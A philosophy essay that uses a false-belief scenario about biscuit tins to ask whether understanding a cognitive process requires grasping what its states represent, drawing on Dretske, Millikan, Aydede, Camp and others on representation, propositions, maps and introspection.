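# Does understanding a cognitive process require stating what it represents?

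## The question and the terms it uses

A cognitive process is something a mind does in producing behaviour, such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning or choosing. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes to understand these processes in people, animals and machines. Most theories in cognitive science explain a process by supposing that it uses representations, which are inner states that stand for things in the world. But a person can know a lot about a process, such as what it is for or which nerve cells take part in it, without knowing what its states represent. The disagreement is over whether that person already understands the process or lacks something until she can state what it represents.

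Sam puts some biscuits in a red tin and leaves the kitchen. While he is away, somebody moves the biscuits to a blue tin. Sam comes back hungry and reaches for the red one. In this example, the question is what an onlooker who has seen everything must grasp to understand his choice.

The design comes from developmental psychology. In 1983 Wimmer and Perner showed children aged three to nine two sketches in which a character puts an object in one place and it moves to another while the character is away. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints their abstract. Sam's belief about where the biscuits are would usually be correct, but the move makes it false. If nobody had moved the biscuits, the onlooker could predict where Sam would reach from his hunger and their position, so a correct prediction would not show whether she had considered his beliefs.

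Even with the transfer, people who know very different things about what Sam did might each claim to understand it, and each would be partly right. One knows he was looking for food. Another knows he believes the biscuits are in the red tin. A third, with a brain scanner far better than any that exists, knows which cells fired and how they moved his arm.

### The terms

Regolin and Vallortigara (2021), in *Rethinking cognition*, say that "cognition" is now used broadly for whatever deals with acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information. Sam does all of this when he sees where the biscuits go, remembers the location, recalls it when he is hungry and acts on it. A sharper definition is hard to find. *The Mark of the Cognitive* observes that it is easy to list cognitive processes but not to say what makes them cognitive, and then ties cognition to actions that an agent's reasons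 explain. Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can identify such a mark in the present state of cognitive science. In *What is cognition?*, eleven authors, including Bayne and Brainard (2019), set out what the word means. The choice of definition matters a little here because, if reasons are part of what makes a process cognitive, anyone who recognises Sam's reach as cognitive has already credited him with a reason, which is close to a belief and a desire. The information-processing definition leaves more room for the position of the person with the scanner, so it is the fairer starting point.

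A representation is a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, often something outside the system, as Martínez explains in *Mental Representation* (2025). Sam's memory of the red tin stands for the location of biscuits he can no longer see. Representations can also be wrong. Martínez gives the example of scrub jays that are wrong about where their food caches are, which is similar to Sam's situation. Sam's memory represents the biscuits as being in the red tin. This is what the philosopher Fred Dretske calls a representational fact, meaning a fact about how a state represents things to be.

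Any representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state that represents, presumably some pattern in Sam's brain, and the content is what it represents, in this case that the biscuits are in the red tin. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine in which two physical states together cause a third. A "realization function" links these physical states to numerals, which are the vehicles, and an "interpretation function" assigns a number to each numeral. The machine adds if, whenever the two causes map to the numbers *n* and *m*, their effect maps to *n* + *m*. For example, states standing for 2 and 3 cause the state standing for 5. The causal steps all take place among the vehicles, so someone could trace each one on a circuit diagram without learning that the machine was adding.

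Concepts are the parts that make up thoughts. Sam's thought about the biscuits uses his concepts of biscuits, red and tins, none of which is true or false by itself. Many theorists add a test, the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint. Under this constraint, a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If Sam can think that the biscuits are stale and that the tea is cold, he can also think that the biscuits are cold and that the tea is stale.

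Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives mental representations, abilities and abstract objects as the main candidates. The onlooker may need the concept of representing, or of believing, its most familiar form, and the dispute affects what would count as evidence that she has it. If concepts are abilities, she has the concept of believing once she can tell believers from non-believers and draw the right conclusions about them. If concepts are mental representations, she must have an inner state that stands for belief, and those abilities are only a sign that she has it.

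A proposition is something that can be true or false and can be stated by a that-clause. For example, "that the biscuits are in the red tin" states a proposition that is true exactly when the biscuits are in that tin. The same proposition can be stated in different words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo and an English speaker who both believe that the earth moves, though Galileo would have said so in Italian.

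Propositional attitudes are states such as belief and desire that have a proposition as their object. A belief should fit the world and is false if it does not, whereas a desire is unsatisfied until the world fits it. Suppose Sam wants to eat a biscuit and believes that the biscuits are in the red tin. He holds this belief the whole time he is out, even when he isn't thinking about biscuits. The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated an everyday rule that connects belief and desire. If someone wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q does, and thinks Q is within his power, he will try to bring Q about, other things being equal. If P is "Sam eats a biscuit" and Q is "Sam opens the red tin", the rule predicts that Sam will try to open the red tin. The prediction would change if he had a different belief. His attitude to the proposition also matters, because if he merely *hoped* the biscuits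 were in the red tin, he might well check the blue one first.

### Three demands in one question

The question of whether understanding a process requires stating what it represents combines three separate demands. The *propositional demand* is that the onlooker grasp a whole proposition, such as that the biscuits are in the red tin, and not merely something to do with biscuits. The *conceptual constraint* is that she have the concepts needed to state the representational fact, above all the concept of representing. She must be able to think of Sam *as* believing something. The *verbal demand* is that she be able to put the content into words.

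These are easy to confuse because ordinary adults watching Sam meet all of them at once, and the literature often names them together. Shea's 2024 entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for instance, dates an "explicit, verbalizable concept of belief" to between a child's third and fourth birthdays. That phrase covers both a concept and the ability to express it. Wimmer and Perner's abstract begins by claiming that understanding someone's wrong belief requires explicitly representing its wrongness in relation to one's own knowledge. This is a strong form of the conceptual constraint, but it leaves open whether "explicitly" means "in words".

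The demands do come apart. Imagine a small child who left the kitchen along with Sam and missed the transfer, as he did. She thinks that the biscuits are in the red tin, and so she expects him to open it. She has hold of the very proposition that Sam believes, and if she can talk she can say it aloud. But she may take it for a plain fact about the kitchen and never think of it as something anyone believes. In that case she has the proposition, and the words for it, without any use of the concept of representation. (One might object that she does not grasp the proposition *as the content of Sam's state*. That is true, but what she lacks is then exactly what the conceptual constraint adds.)

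A neighbour who drops in late has the opposite problem. She is an adult and has the concept of belief, and she can tell from Sam's manner that he has a definite idea of where the biscuits are. But she did not see the packing or the moving, so until he reaches out she cannot say which tin he has in mind. She knows that Sam has a belief but cannot complete the sentence "Sam believes that...".

The onlooker could also be a man who lost his speech after a stroke but can still think clearly. He watches the transfer, points to the red tin before Sam gets to it, and winces on Sam's behalf. If he thinks that Sam believes the biscuits are in the red tin, he has the proposition and the concept but cannot produce the sentence. This case is less clear than the child's or the neighbour's, because someone could doubt that anything besides words would show he has precisely that thought. Still, according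 to the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, we seem to have concepts that we have no word for and cannot readily express. If so, having a thought is at least different from having a sentence for it.

### Sam's states and the onlooker's grasp of them

The word "propositional" causes a further confusion because it can apply to Sam's mental states or to the onlooker's understanding of them, and the two may not have the same form.

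The philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object and the vehicle of understanding helps separate Sam's belief from an onlooker's representation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains the distinction with a fuel gauge. A driver who glances at the gauge uses it to form a belief about the petrol. If she thinks about the gauge itself and how it represents the petrol, she has a representation of a representation. An onlooker who thinks about Sam's belief is like the driver thinking about her gauge. Sam uses the belief to deal with biscuits, but it is the object of the onlooker's understanding, and the vehicle is some state of her own.

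Fodor reasoned that because the content of Sam's state is a proposition, the state's vehicle must have the structure of a sentence in an inner language of thought. Others who accept inner representations deny this or leave it open, and some point out that maps, too, can have parts that combine systematically. So Sam may find his way to the red tin by something like a map of the kitchen, and the onlooker may still report the result in a that-clause, which may or may not capture everything in his map. The word "propositional" can cause confusion here, because psychologists also use it for the format of a vehicle, as Martínez notes of the old controversy over whether mental images are sentence-like or picture-like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Representation*, the current literature is also unclear on whether the contrast between conceptual and non-conceptual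 concerns what a state represents or only the style of its vehicle.

An onlooker can sometimes attribute a proposition to a system when nothing inside the system corresponds to it. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess-playing computer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts. It may make sense to say that the computer thinks it is good to get its queen out early, even if its program has no representation with that content. Dennett meant this as an objection to the view that beliefs are inner representations, and Fodor and others have replied to it. Whoever is right, the example shows that a that-clause can be useful for prediction before anyone has found a matching inner state.

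There is a simpler way for the onlooker to know a proposition about Sam without knowing what he believes. "His choice is goal-based" is a true proposition, and a person who understands it has the concept of a goal and can put what she knows into words. But it gives none of Sam's beliefs, and it would fit a reach for the blue tin as well as it fits his reach for the red one. Someone could know many such truths about Sam without knowing that he thought the biscuits were in the red tin. So if full understanding requires propositions about what his states represent, the onlooker has to know those propositions, and other propositional knowledge about Sam is not enough.

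### Two senses of "low-level"

The phrase "low-level understanding" has two natural but almost opposite meanings. It can describe a person who knows only that Sam's choice is goal-based, or the person with the scanner, who knows the workings of every cell.

*Coarse* understanding is a grasp of the general kind of a process without its particular contents. It is low in detail, and it comes in degrees. "He is doing something on purpose" is coarser than "he is after food", and a very fine description could even put a number on how sure Sam is of the red tin. *Mechanistic* understanding is a grasp of the parts and operations of a process in terms that leave out what they represent. It is low in a different sense, because it sits low in a hierarchy of descriptions. The best-known hierarchy is the vision scientist David Marr's. Its top level is the function a system computes, its middle level is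 the procedure the system uses to compute it, and its bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Mechanistic understanding of Sam belongs towards the bottom, and it can have any amount of detail.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person understands when they know what caused something but not the mechanism. In an example from Bradford Skow, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding, a person knows that litmus paper turned red because it had been in acid, but not how acid does this. Skow denies that she understands why the paper turned red. Stephen Grimm answers that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, since people seem to understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions, even if they don't know the chemistry. Paulina Sliwa thinks people in such cases have some understanding,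 though perhaps not a lot.

Litmus paper has no beliefs, however, so in Skow's case the obvious thing to ask for is the missing mechanism. In Sam's case, we can ask for the mechanism or for what he thought. Someone who starts from "he was after food" can add the nerve cells one by one without adding that he thought the biscuits were in the red tin, or add that thought without learning anything about the nerve cells.

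## What a representational fact is

In his 1995 book *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske uses a car's speedometer to explain how a person could know all about Sam's nerve cells without knowing what he thought. As Jun (2015) recounts in *Dretske on Introspection and Knowledge*, a speedometer has the function of providing information about the car's speed, and its pointer moves as the speed changes. Dretske counts the fact that the instrument has this function as representational, along with the fact that its pointing at "37" means 37 mph. Facts about its physical design are not representational. In an old speedometer, a cable turns as the car moves and pushes the pointer round the dial. An engineer could describe exactly how this works without mentioning miles per hour.

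The engineer's description is about a representation, the speedometer, but it leaves out what the speedometer represents. Dretske thinks many facts about the brain are like this. Sam's brain has two hemispheres, for example, but nobody could work out from this what Sam thinks.

The word "function" matters because instruments carry much information that they don't represent. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, gives the example of a thermometer that reads below freezing for a long time. Its readings may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but nobody designed thermometers to indicate sales, so they represent only the temperature. Designers give instruments their functions, and Dretske thinks evolution and learning do the same for the states of animals.

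Two cars can have the same mechanism and different representational facts. Suppose a speedometer works by measuring how fast the axle turns, and two owners fit it to cars with different tyres. When the axles turn at the same rate, both pointers move to the same position, but the car with larger tyres travels further. If the axles turn 800 times a minute, tyres that measure 5.5 feet around carry a car 4,400 feet in that minute, which is 50 mph. Tyres that measure 6.6 feet around carry it 5,280 feet, or one mile, which is 60 mph. So one owner writes "50" at that position on the dial and the other writes "60". (The two speeds are Dretske's, and the other figures are illustrative.)

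An engineer who compared the two mechanisms would find no difference. She could read the numbers off the dials, but Sam's brain has no numbers written on it. In both cars, the pointer position also means how fast the axle is turning. Dretske compares this shared meaning to sensory experience, whose content evolution has fixed. He compares the speed to belief, whose content depends on what the individual has learned.

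### Errors and unreadable vehicles

A representational fact can hold even when the representation is wrong. Jun gives Dretske's rule for a pressure gauge. If a properly working gauge moves its pointer to a certain position when the pressure is 10 psi (pounds per square inch), then a gauge with its pointer in that position represents the pressure as 10 psi. Under this rule, what the gauge represents doesn't depend on the actual pressure. If the tank is at 14 psi, the gauge still represents it as 10, which is why the reading is an error. Sam's belief is wrong in the same way.

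Suppose the markings on the gauge have worn off. Dretske thinks an observer can recover their meaning by calibration. The observer measures the pressure in the tank by some independent method and notes where the pointer is. If the tank is at 14 psi and the gauge is working, that position means 14 psi. But if the gauge is faulty, she may conclude that a position means 14 psi when it means 10, and so miss the error. An onlooker would make the same mistake about Sam if she matched his state of mind to where the biscuits are now and concluded that he thinks they are in the blue tin.

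She couldn't avoid this mistake just by examining the vehicle more closely, because a vehicle need not have the properties it represents. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske notes that a police speed detector can represent a car as going 100 mph while the detector stands still, and that a book about dragons contains no dragons. He compares looking into someone's brain to looking into a book in Chinese without knowing the language. The reader can see the Chinese characters clearly but can't tell what the story is about.

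Seeing the vehicles can still help, even though the comparison shows that it is not enough. Scholars have deciphered unknown scripts by combining the marks with other evidence, such as where the texts were found and what people used them for. Similarly, the person with the scanner might work out what Sam's brain states represent if she also knew what he had seen and how he tends to behave. She would then know something about Sam that the scans alone did not contain.

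### What gives a state its content

Nobody assigned meanings to Sam's brain states the way a manufacturer assigns meanings to the positions on a gauge. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what determines the content of such states, and they often test them using the example of a frog. Some state of the frog's visual system makes it dart out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, and the accounts disagree about what that state represents.

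The simplest account appeals to the information that a state carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* starts with a crude version, on which a state represents whatever causes it. This leaves no room for error. If passing grit sets off a frog's tongue, the frog's state represents grit too, so the frog has not made a mistake. Dretske's early work uses a stricter notion of information, on which a state *indicates* a condition only if the probability of that condition, given the state, is 1 in the right background circumstances. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if only visitors ring it, but not if squirrels ring it too. However, a state can't be wrong about what it indicates in this sense, so representing something must be different from indicating it.

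Dretske's later account adds biological function, as the speedometer example suggests. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can have that function even when it fails to perform it. But the history of a state may fit more than one function. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards, where they die. The magnets have then misrepresented the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit what the magnets did for the bacteria's ancestors. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, considers this kind of indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories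 of content, and argues that the existing accounts cannot solve it.

Ruth Millikan also relies on evolution and learning, but she looks at how an animal uses a state. She asks what had to be true of the world when using the state helped the animal's ancestors. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on her account the frog's state represents frog food and not merely something small, dark and moving. David Papineau has a similar account of beliefs. His example is a person who goes to the fridge for food, but the same reasoning applies to Sam. Reaching for the red tin would satisfy Sam's desire for biscuits only if the biscuits were in it, so the belief that leads him to reach for it represents the biscuits as being there.

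Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is an objection to accounts based on use. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures, some of whom inherit a new mechanism that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation and climb a hill every morning to get it from the sunrise or from red flowers. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, who hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mechanism spreads. On Millikan's account, the new state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made it useful. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly approach it, which suggests that they were looking for red. Millikan accepts this consequence of her account, and replies that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it.

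Another approach starts with an interpreter. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a project David Lewis set out in 1974, in which we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson's version limits the interpreter to facts about behaviour. Some philosophers hold that the content of Karl's states just is whatever the best interpretation assigns to them. One worry is that several interpretations might be equally good. The account also has trouble explaining where content comes from, because the interpreter's judgements about Karl have content too, and using them to explain all content would be circular.

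The onlooker can understand Sam without settling this dispute, because all the accounts can agree on what his belief represents. Seeing the biscuits go into the red tin produced the belief, his memory presumably has the function of keeping such information, his reach will succeed only if the belief is true, and crediting him with it makes sense of what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares recognising mental states to recognising water, which people can do without being experts on its fundamental nature. The accounts are more likely to disagree about simple creatures, which give no verbal reports and show little other behaviour to go on.

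The dispute matters more for the person with the scanner, because if content depends on function and function depends on history, a complete scan of Sam's brain at one moment would not settle what his states represent. Dretske accepts that two brains could be physically indistinguishable even though only one of them has thoughts. Many find this hard to believe because of Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on these accounts his mental states have no content, or he has no mental states at all. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends the function-based approach against this intuition, but reports an informal survey in which the intuition was the most important reason philosophers gave for rejecting the approach. Someone who rejects it can still keep Dretske's distinction,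 because accepting that the two speedometers represent different things despite having the same mechanism does not require a view about Swampman.

### Sentences, possible worlds and maps

The propositional demand requires the onlooker to grasp a whole proposition. A speedometer reading seems to be less than a proposition, because "37 mph" is not true or false until it is applied to something. On Dretske's account, as Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, the instrument represents only a property. Which car has that property depends on where someone has installed the instrument, and is not a representational fact. Still, we can turn the reading into a proposition by adding "something", as in "something is going 37 mph". Dretske does this for a faulty radar screen, which can represent that something is approaching from the east when there is no aircraft there. So we can use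 a that-clause to state what even a gauge represents, but whether that content is propositional depends on what propositions are.

On one standard view, propositions are structured like sentences, with concepts as their parts. On another, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The proposition that the biscuits are in the red tin is then the set of all worlds in which they are there, and it is true if the actual world is in that set.

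The possible-worlds view treats 2 + 2 = 4 and 7 + 5 = 12 as a single proposition, because both are true in every possible world and so have the same set of worlds. But a child may believe the first without yet believing the second. Sentence-like propositions avoid this problem because they have different parts, but they may not suit representations that are unlike sentences. Camp (2018) notes in *Why Maps are Not Propositional* that theorists often assume there are just two basic kinds of representation, pictorial and propositional, and that maps do not fit neatly into either.

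Maps certainly have some kind of content. King (2024), in *The Contents of Maps*, observes that they represent the world accurately or inaccurately, and that people talk about believing or doubting them. On the possible-worlds view, this is enough to make their content propositional. A map of Sam's kitchen corresponds to the set of worlds in which things are where the map puts them. The sentence-like view also requires a particular structure. Camp argues that propositional structure is, roughly, digital (it has discrete parts), universal (the same way of combining parts works for any subject matter), asymmetrical (the parts play different roles, as a subject and a predicate do) and recursive (the results can be parts of further propositions). She finds little evidence that maps have these features. Instead, their parts form a single arrangement without a hierarchy, which can still have its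 own formal semantics and logic. Other philosophers think that maps have the same recursive structure as language.

Chalmers widens the category to cover such cases. His *generalized propositional attitudes* include attitudes other than ordinary belief and desire, and their objects can be sets of worlds or spatial structures as well as sentence-like propositions. A mouse with a map-like representation of places has a generalized propositional attitude, because the map can be right or wrong. So does a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This makes the propositional demand much easier to meet. If the content of a thermostat's state can meet it, the demand requires little more than some way for things to be, or to become, that fits the state.

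Some attitudes may not have a proposition as their object. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can love that her favourite director has a new film coming out, but she can also simply love the director. The sentence "she loves the director" has no that-clause, and this love is not true or false. Chalmers says that worship similarly has a thing as its object, not a proposition, and that intention may have an action as its object. He admits that calling such states propositional attitudes, even generalized ones, may be a stretch.

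Someone who thinks that all attitudes are propositional can try to supply the missing proposition. This works well for wanting chocolate, since a person who wants chocolate presumably wants it to be the case that she has some. It works less well for love. A woman who loves the director may believe that he is talented and want him to be happy, but another person could have the same belief and desire without loving him. Perhaps a longer list of beliefs and desires would be enough, but we can know that she loves him without having one.

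So the propositional demand is too strong if it applies to everything an onlooker might understand about Sam. She can know that he is fond of biscuits without completing a sentence such as "Sam believes that ...", and his fondness explains part of what he does. But to explain why he reaches for the red tin, she needs a content that can be right or wrong about where the biscuits are, whether it is structured like a sentence or a map.

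### Putting a map into sentences

Suppose Sam does use something like a map of the kitchen, and the onlooker reports it in sentences. Everything she reports may be true, but she will probably leave out some of the content. A map of ten objects shows the distance between each pair, or 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 distances. If Sam sees that one object has moved, he can correct its distances from the other nine by moving one mark. The onlooker could list all 45 distances, but she would have to correct nine of them, and her list wouldn't show that all nine changed for the same reason.

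She will also lose detail if she has fewer words and concepts than Sam has distinguishable states. Skokowski reports Dretske's example that most people can experience hundreds of shades of colour but have only a few dozen categories for them. If she says that Sam remembers a red tin, she leaves out the shade he might use to tell it from other red tins.

Sentences can also add concepts that the subject lacks. Dretske argues that seeing five fingers is different from seeing four, even for a child who cannot count. Adults can describe the child's experience using the concept of five, which the child does not have. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that the maps mammals use to navigate are non-conceptual in this way. If they are right, a sentence about where an animal represents its food as being may correctly describe the place using concepts the animal lacks. The onlooker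 would be wrong only if she took the sentence to show which concepts the animal has.

The most important loss may be what the map represents by leaving a place blank. Rescorla argues in *Predication and cartographic representation* that when a mark is missing from a place on a map, the map represents the corresponding property as absent there. Sentences generally don't work this way. "There are biscuits in the red tin" does not imply that there are none in the blue one. But if Sam's map marks biscuits on the red tin and not on the blue one, it represents the blue tin as having none. The onlooker can add a sentence about the blue tin to her report, but she has to know that the blank meant something. Otherwise, if the lid of the red tin gets stuck, she won't know whether Sam will keep pulling at it or try the blue tin.

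## Whether one needs the concept of representation

Suppose the onlooker has the content of Sam's map right, including its blank places. She still has to take that content as something Sam believes. The small child who left the kitchen with him had the same content, but took it for a plain fact about biscuits. According to the conceptual constraint, what the child lacks is a concept, and nobody can understand a representational fact without it. The argument for the constraint goes like this:

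1. To understand a fact is to represent it conceptually, with concepts for the things and relations that make it up.
2. Representing is one of the relations that make up a representational fact.
3. So to understand a representational fact, one needs the concept of representing.

The speedometer shows why someone might accept the second step. The fact that the pointer's position means 37 mph involves a position, a speed and the relation of meaning between them. A person who thought of only the position and the speed would not grasp that fact, just as nobody understands that Ann is taller than Bob merely by thinking of Ann and Bob. The first step is more doubtful, because animals and infants seem to represent a great deal that they have no concepts for.

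The constraint demands what cognitive scientists call *metarepresentation*. Zenon Pylyshyn used the idea in a 1978 comment on when we are justified in attributing beliefs, and Josef Perner took it up in his 1991 book *Understanding the Representational Mind*. For both, the thinker must represent the relation between a representation and what it represents. Jun retells Dretske's example of a photograph of Sam. Someone who thinks of the photograph as a piece of paper weighing two grams has represented a representation, but this is metarepresentation only if she also thinks of it as a picture of Sam.

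The person with the brain scanner is like someone weighing the photograph, as long as she thinks only about cells. A toddler may look at the same photograph and call out "Sam!", thinking only of Sam and not of the photograph as paper or as a picture. The child who thinks only about the biscuits is like this toddler.

### Introspection as displaced perception

Dretske worked out how metarepresentation could happen when the onlooker is also the subject. He thinks that we introspect, or know our own mental states, by looking outwards, though it is natural to imagine introspection as looking inwards.

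Dretske gives the example of a woman who steps on a bathroom scale and sees the pointer at 170. She assumes that the pointer would not be there unless she weighed about 170 pounds, and so she learns her weight. Dretske calls this *displaced perception*, because she perceives one thing and learns a fact about another. Cheng, in *Privileged Access to Information*, gives the general form. Someone knows that *k* is F by perceiving that *h* is G, together with a "connecting belief" that *h* would not be G unless *k* were probably F. In this example *k* is the woman and *h* is the scale. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Dretske on introspection*, quote Dretske's remark that people who lacked the connecting belief would perceive the same scale but not the fact that they weigh so many pounds.

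Suppose Sam is looking at the red tin and wants to know what his experience is like. On Dretske's account, he attends to the tin, not to the experience. The tin looks red to him, and he relies on a connecting belief, which Skokowski states as the belief that experiences of a property generally indicate that property reliably. He then knows that he is having an experience of red. Dretske supports this with the example of a person asked to describe the experience of tasting wine, who has nothing to attend to except the wine.

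Introspection differs from weighing oneself in one way. If the scale is broken, the woman gets her weight wrong. But if the tin is orange and only looks red under the kitchen light, Sam can still learn that his experience is of red, because he is learning how he represents the tin, not what colour it is.

A pressure gauge does not know what pressure it represents, even though it seems better placed to know than an outside observer. The observer has to calibrate the gauge, whereas the gauge is already in the state that carries the information. Dretske thinks this advantage is the source of the special authority people have about their own minds. Cheng explains that a scale, which is a similar case, cannot form a conceptual representation of what a scale is, what the person standing on it is, or how the two are related. It therefore has no connecting belief, and carrying all the information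 is not enough.

The gauge's failure is weaker support for the conceptual constraint than it looks. A gauge has no concepts or beliefs of any kind, so its failure doesn't show that the concept of representing is the one that matters. A fairer test is someone who has plenty of ordinary concepts and lacks only that one. Dretske discusses such a person in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*. You can find out whether three-year-old Suzy thinks Daddy is home by asking her whether he is, so she can state what she believes. But psychologists report that a typical three-year-old has no developed concept of belief, and Dretske concludes that Suzy can't understand that she believes it.

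Dretske makes a related point in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* Someone who sees beer in the fridge does not learn from the beer that she is seeing it. Similarly, Suzy's thought is about Daddy, and nothing in its content is about her thinking. If he has described Suzy correctly, her case is much better evidence for the constraint than the gauge is.

### Aydede's objection

In *Is Introspection Inferential?*, Aydede (2002) agrees that people know their own experiences but denies that they infer this knowledge in the way Dretske describes. He imagines someone watching a red ball move across a grey background. On Dretske's account, she must infer that she is seeing the ball as red from her belief that it is red. Aydede can find no true connecting belief that would allow this inference.

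She could start with "If the ball is red, I am seeing it as red." But she knows this is often false, because balls stay red when she looks elsewhere. "If I have come to believe that the ball is red, I am seeing it as red" is no better, because someone might have told her the ball's colour. Using this second conditional would also require her to know what she believes, which already takes introspection.

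A more promising version applies only to beliefs she has not inferred from anything else. Suppose she has learned, perhaps by observing other people, that colours go with sight and sounds with hearing. If she finds herself with an uninferred belief about a colour, she can conclude that she is seeing. Aydede objects that she would have to know how she formed the belief. If she can tell directly that she did not infer it, there seems little reason to deny that she can tell directly that it came from seeing. Shapes are also a problem, because she can form the same belief that a ball is round by seeing it or by feeling it. Itches raise a further problem, because someone whose back itches seems to infer a disturbance in her skin from the itch, if she infers anything, rather than the itch from the disturbance.

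One possible reply for Dretske, which Cheng reports, is that the connecting belief doesn't have to be true for introspection to give knowledge. This is hard to accept. Aydede argues that if people regularly relied on a false premise, their introspective beliefs would be true only by luck. Byrne and Paul have a similar worry about Dretske's claim that the perception can be mistaken too. They refer to Gettier cases, in which a person reasons from a justified but false belief to a true belief that most philosophers say isn't knowledge.

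A better reply replaces the connecting belief with a rule. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, describe such a rule from the philosopher Alex Byrne: "If P, then believe that you believe that P". The general claim "if P, I believe that P" is false, since there are many truths that any given person doesn't believe. But a person who tries to follow the rule will apply it only when she takes P to be true, and then she does believe P. Sam would start from the false premise that the biscuits are in the red tin and correctly conclude that he believes they are. His inference is unsound, but it reliably gives him the truth about what he believes. However, this defends only our knowledge of our beliefs. It does not help with Aydede's red ball, because a person can believe the ball is red without seeing it.

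In later work Dretske dropped the connecting belief and held that awareness of an object's colour directly reveals what kind of experience one is having. This fits the feeling that we know our experiences immediately. But Cheng points out that a young child and an adult looking at the same red flower are aware of the same red, though normally only the adult is aware of having an experience of red. The obvious explanation is that the adult has concepts of flowers and experiences and knows how they are related, which brings the connecting belief back. Cheng suggests that people need this belief only while they are learning. A child reaches for ice cream, later says "Ice cream!", and eventually says "I want ice cream", which expresses her desire as directly as the reaching did.

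Dretske and Aydede both require the introspector to have certain concepts, so the conceptual constraint depends little on which of them is right. Aydede observes that Dretske's model requires a concept such as experience or representation. Aydede's own preferred example of an introspective judgement, roughly "this is how the redness of the ball is visually experienced", also requires the concepts of red and of visual experience. *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, by Aydede and Güzeldere, builds an account of sensory concepts on Dretske's theory of information. If Aydede is right, Dretske is wrong about how Sam gets from the tin to a fact about his experience, but Sam still needs the concept to grasp that fact.

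### Representing without concepts

Dretske himself gives a reason to doubt that representing a fact requires concepts. A cat can smell burning toast, though it doesn't know what toast is and so cannot smell it *as* burning toast. Someone with no concept of a piano can hear one being played. If the senses can represent toast and pianos without concepts of them, perhaps some other capacity can represent representations without the concept of representation.

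Dretske would say that the cat is aware of a thing and not of a fact. He distinguishes seeing an artichoke from seeing that it is an artichoke, and thinks that only the second requires concepts. Byrne and Paul doubt that this is the right place to draw the line. A straight stick in water looks bent, and experiencing it as bent seems fact-like even though it is sensory. They are probably right, but the argument for the constraint can still hold, because it concerns *understanding* facts. The cat may leave the kitchen because of the smell, but it will not work out that somebody has forgotten their breakfast.

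José Luis Bermúdez's 1998 book *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, as Musholt describes it in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, extends nonconceptual representation to the self. Through perception, a creature gets information about its own position and what it can do, as well as about the objects around it. Seeing a tin as within reach, for instance, involves information about the perceiver. Bermúdez thinks such states have the marks of thoughts about oneself: they refer non-accidentally to the perceiver, bear immediately on what to do, and leave no room for mistaking someone else for oneself. A person who feels that her legs are crossed might be wrong that they are crossed, but she doesn't wonder whose legs they are. If animals and infants can represent themselves without a concept of the self, one can ask whether they could also represent their own mental states without a concept of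 those states.

Musholt replies that perception carries information about the perceiver without representing her. Similarly, a photograph taken from a doorway shows where the photographer stood, although she isn't in it. Musholt thinks a creature can have a perspective without representing it as a perspective, and that people make the information explicit by applying a concept of the self. She admits that she may not have a convincing argument against every alternative. But even if Bermúdez is right about the self, his examples don't refute the conceptual constraint, because seeing a tin as within reach may represent a tin and a body, but it does not represent the seeing as something that could be accurate or inaccurate.

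Evans's generality constraint helps explain what the concept of representation would add. It requires a thinker to be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts, and a thought about belief has parts for the person, the attitude and the content. If the onlooker can think that Sam *believes the biscuits are in the red tin* and that Ann *hopes the tea is hot*, she should also be able to think that Ann believes the biscuits are in the red tin and that Sam hopes the tea is hot. In all, she should be able to think eight thoughts, one for each combination of person, attitude and content.

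A woman might instead merely feel a twinge of unease whenever Sam is about to look in the wrong place. Even if the twinge were always reliable, it has no parts to recombine, so she can't use it to consider what Sam would do if he had seen the biscuits move, or what Ann would do if she had left the room instead. It would be odd to say that she understood why he reaches for the red tin. I think the premise about understanding is plausible because of cases like this, not because of any general claim that only concepts can represent.

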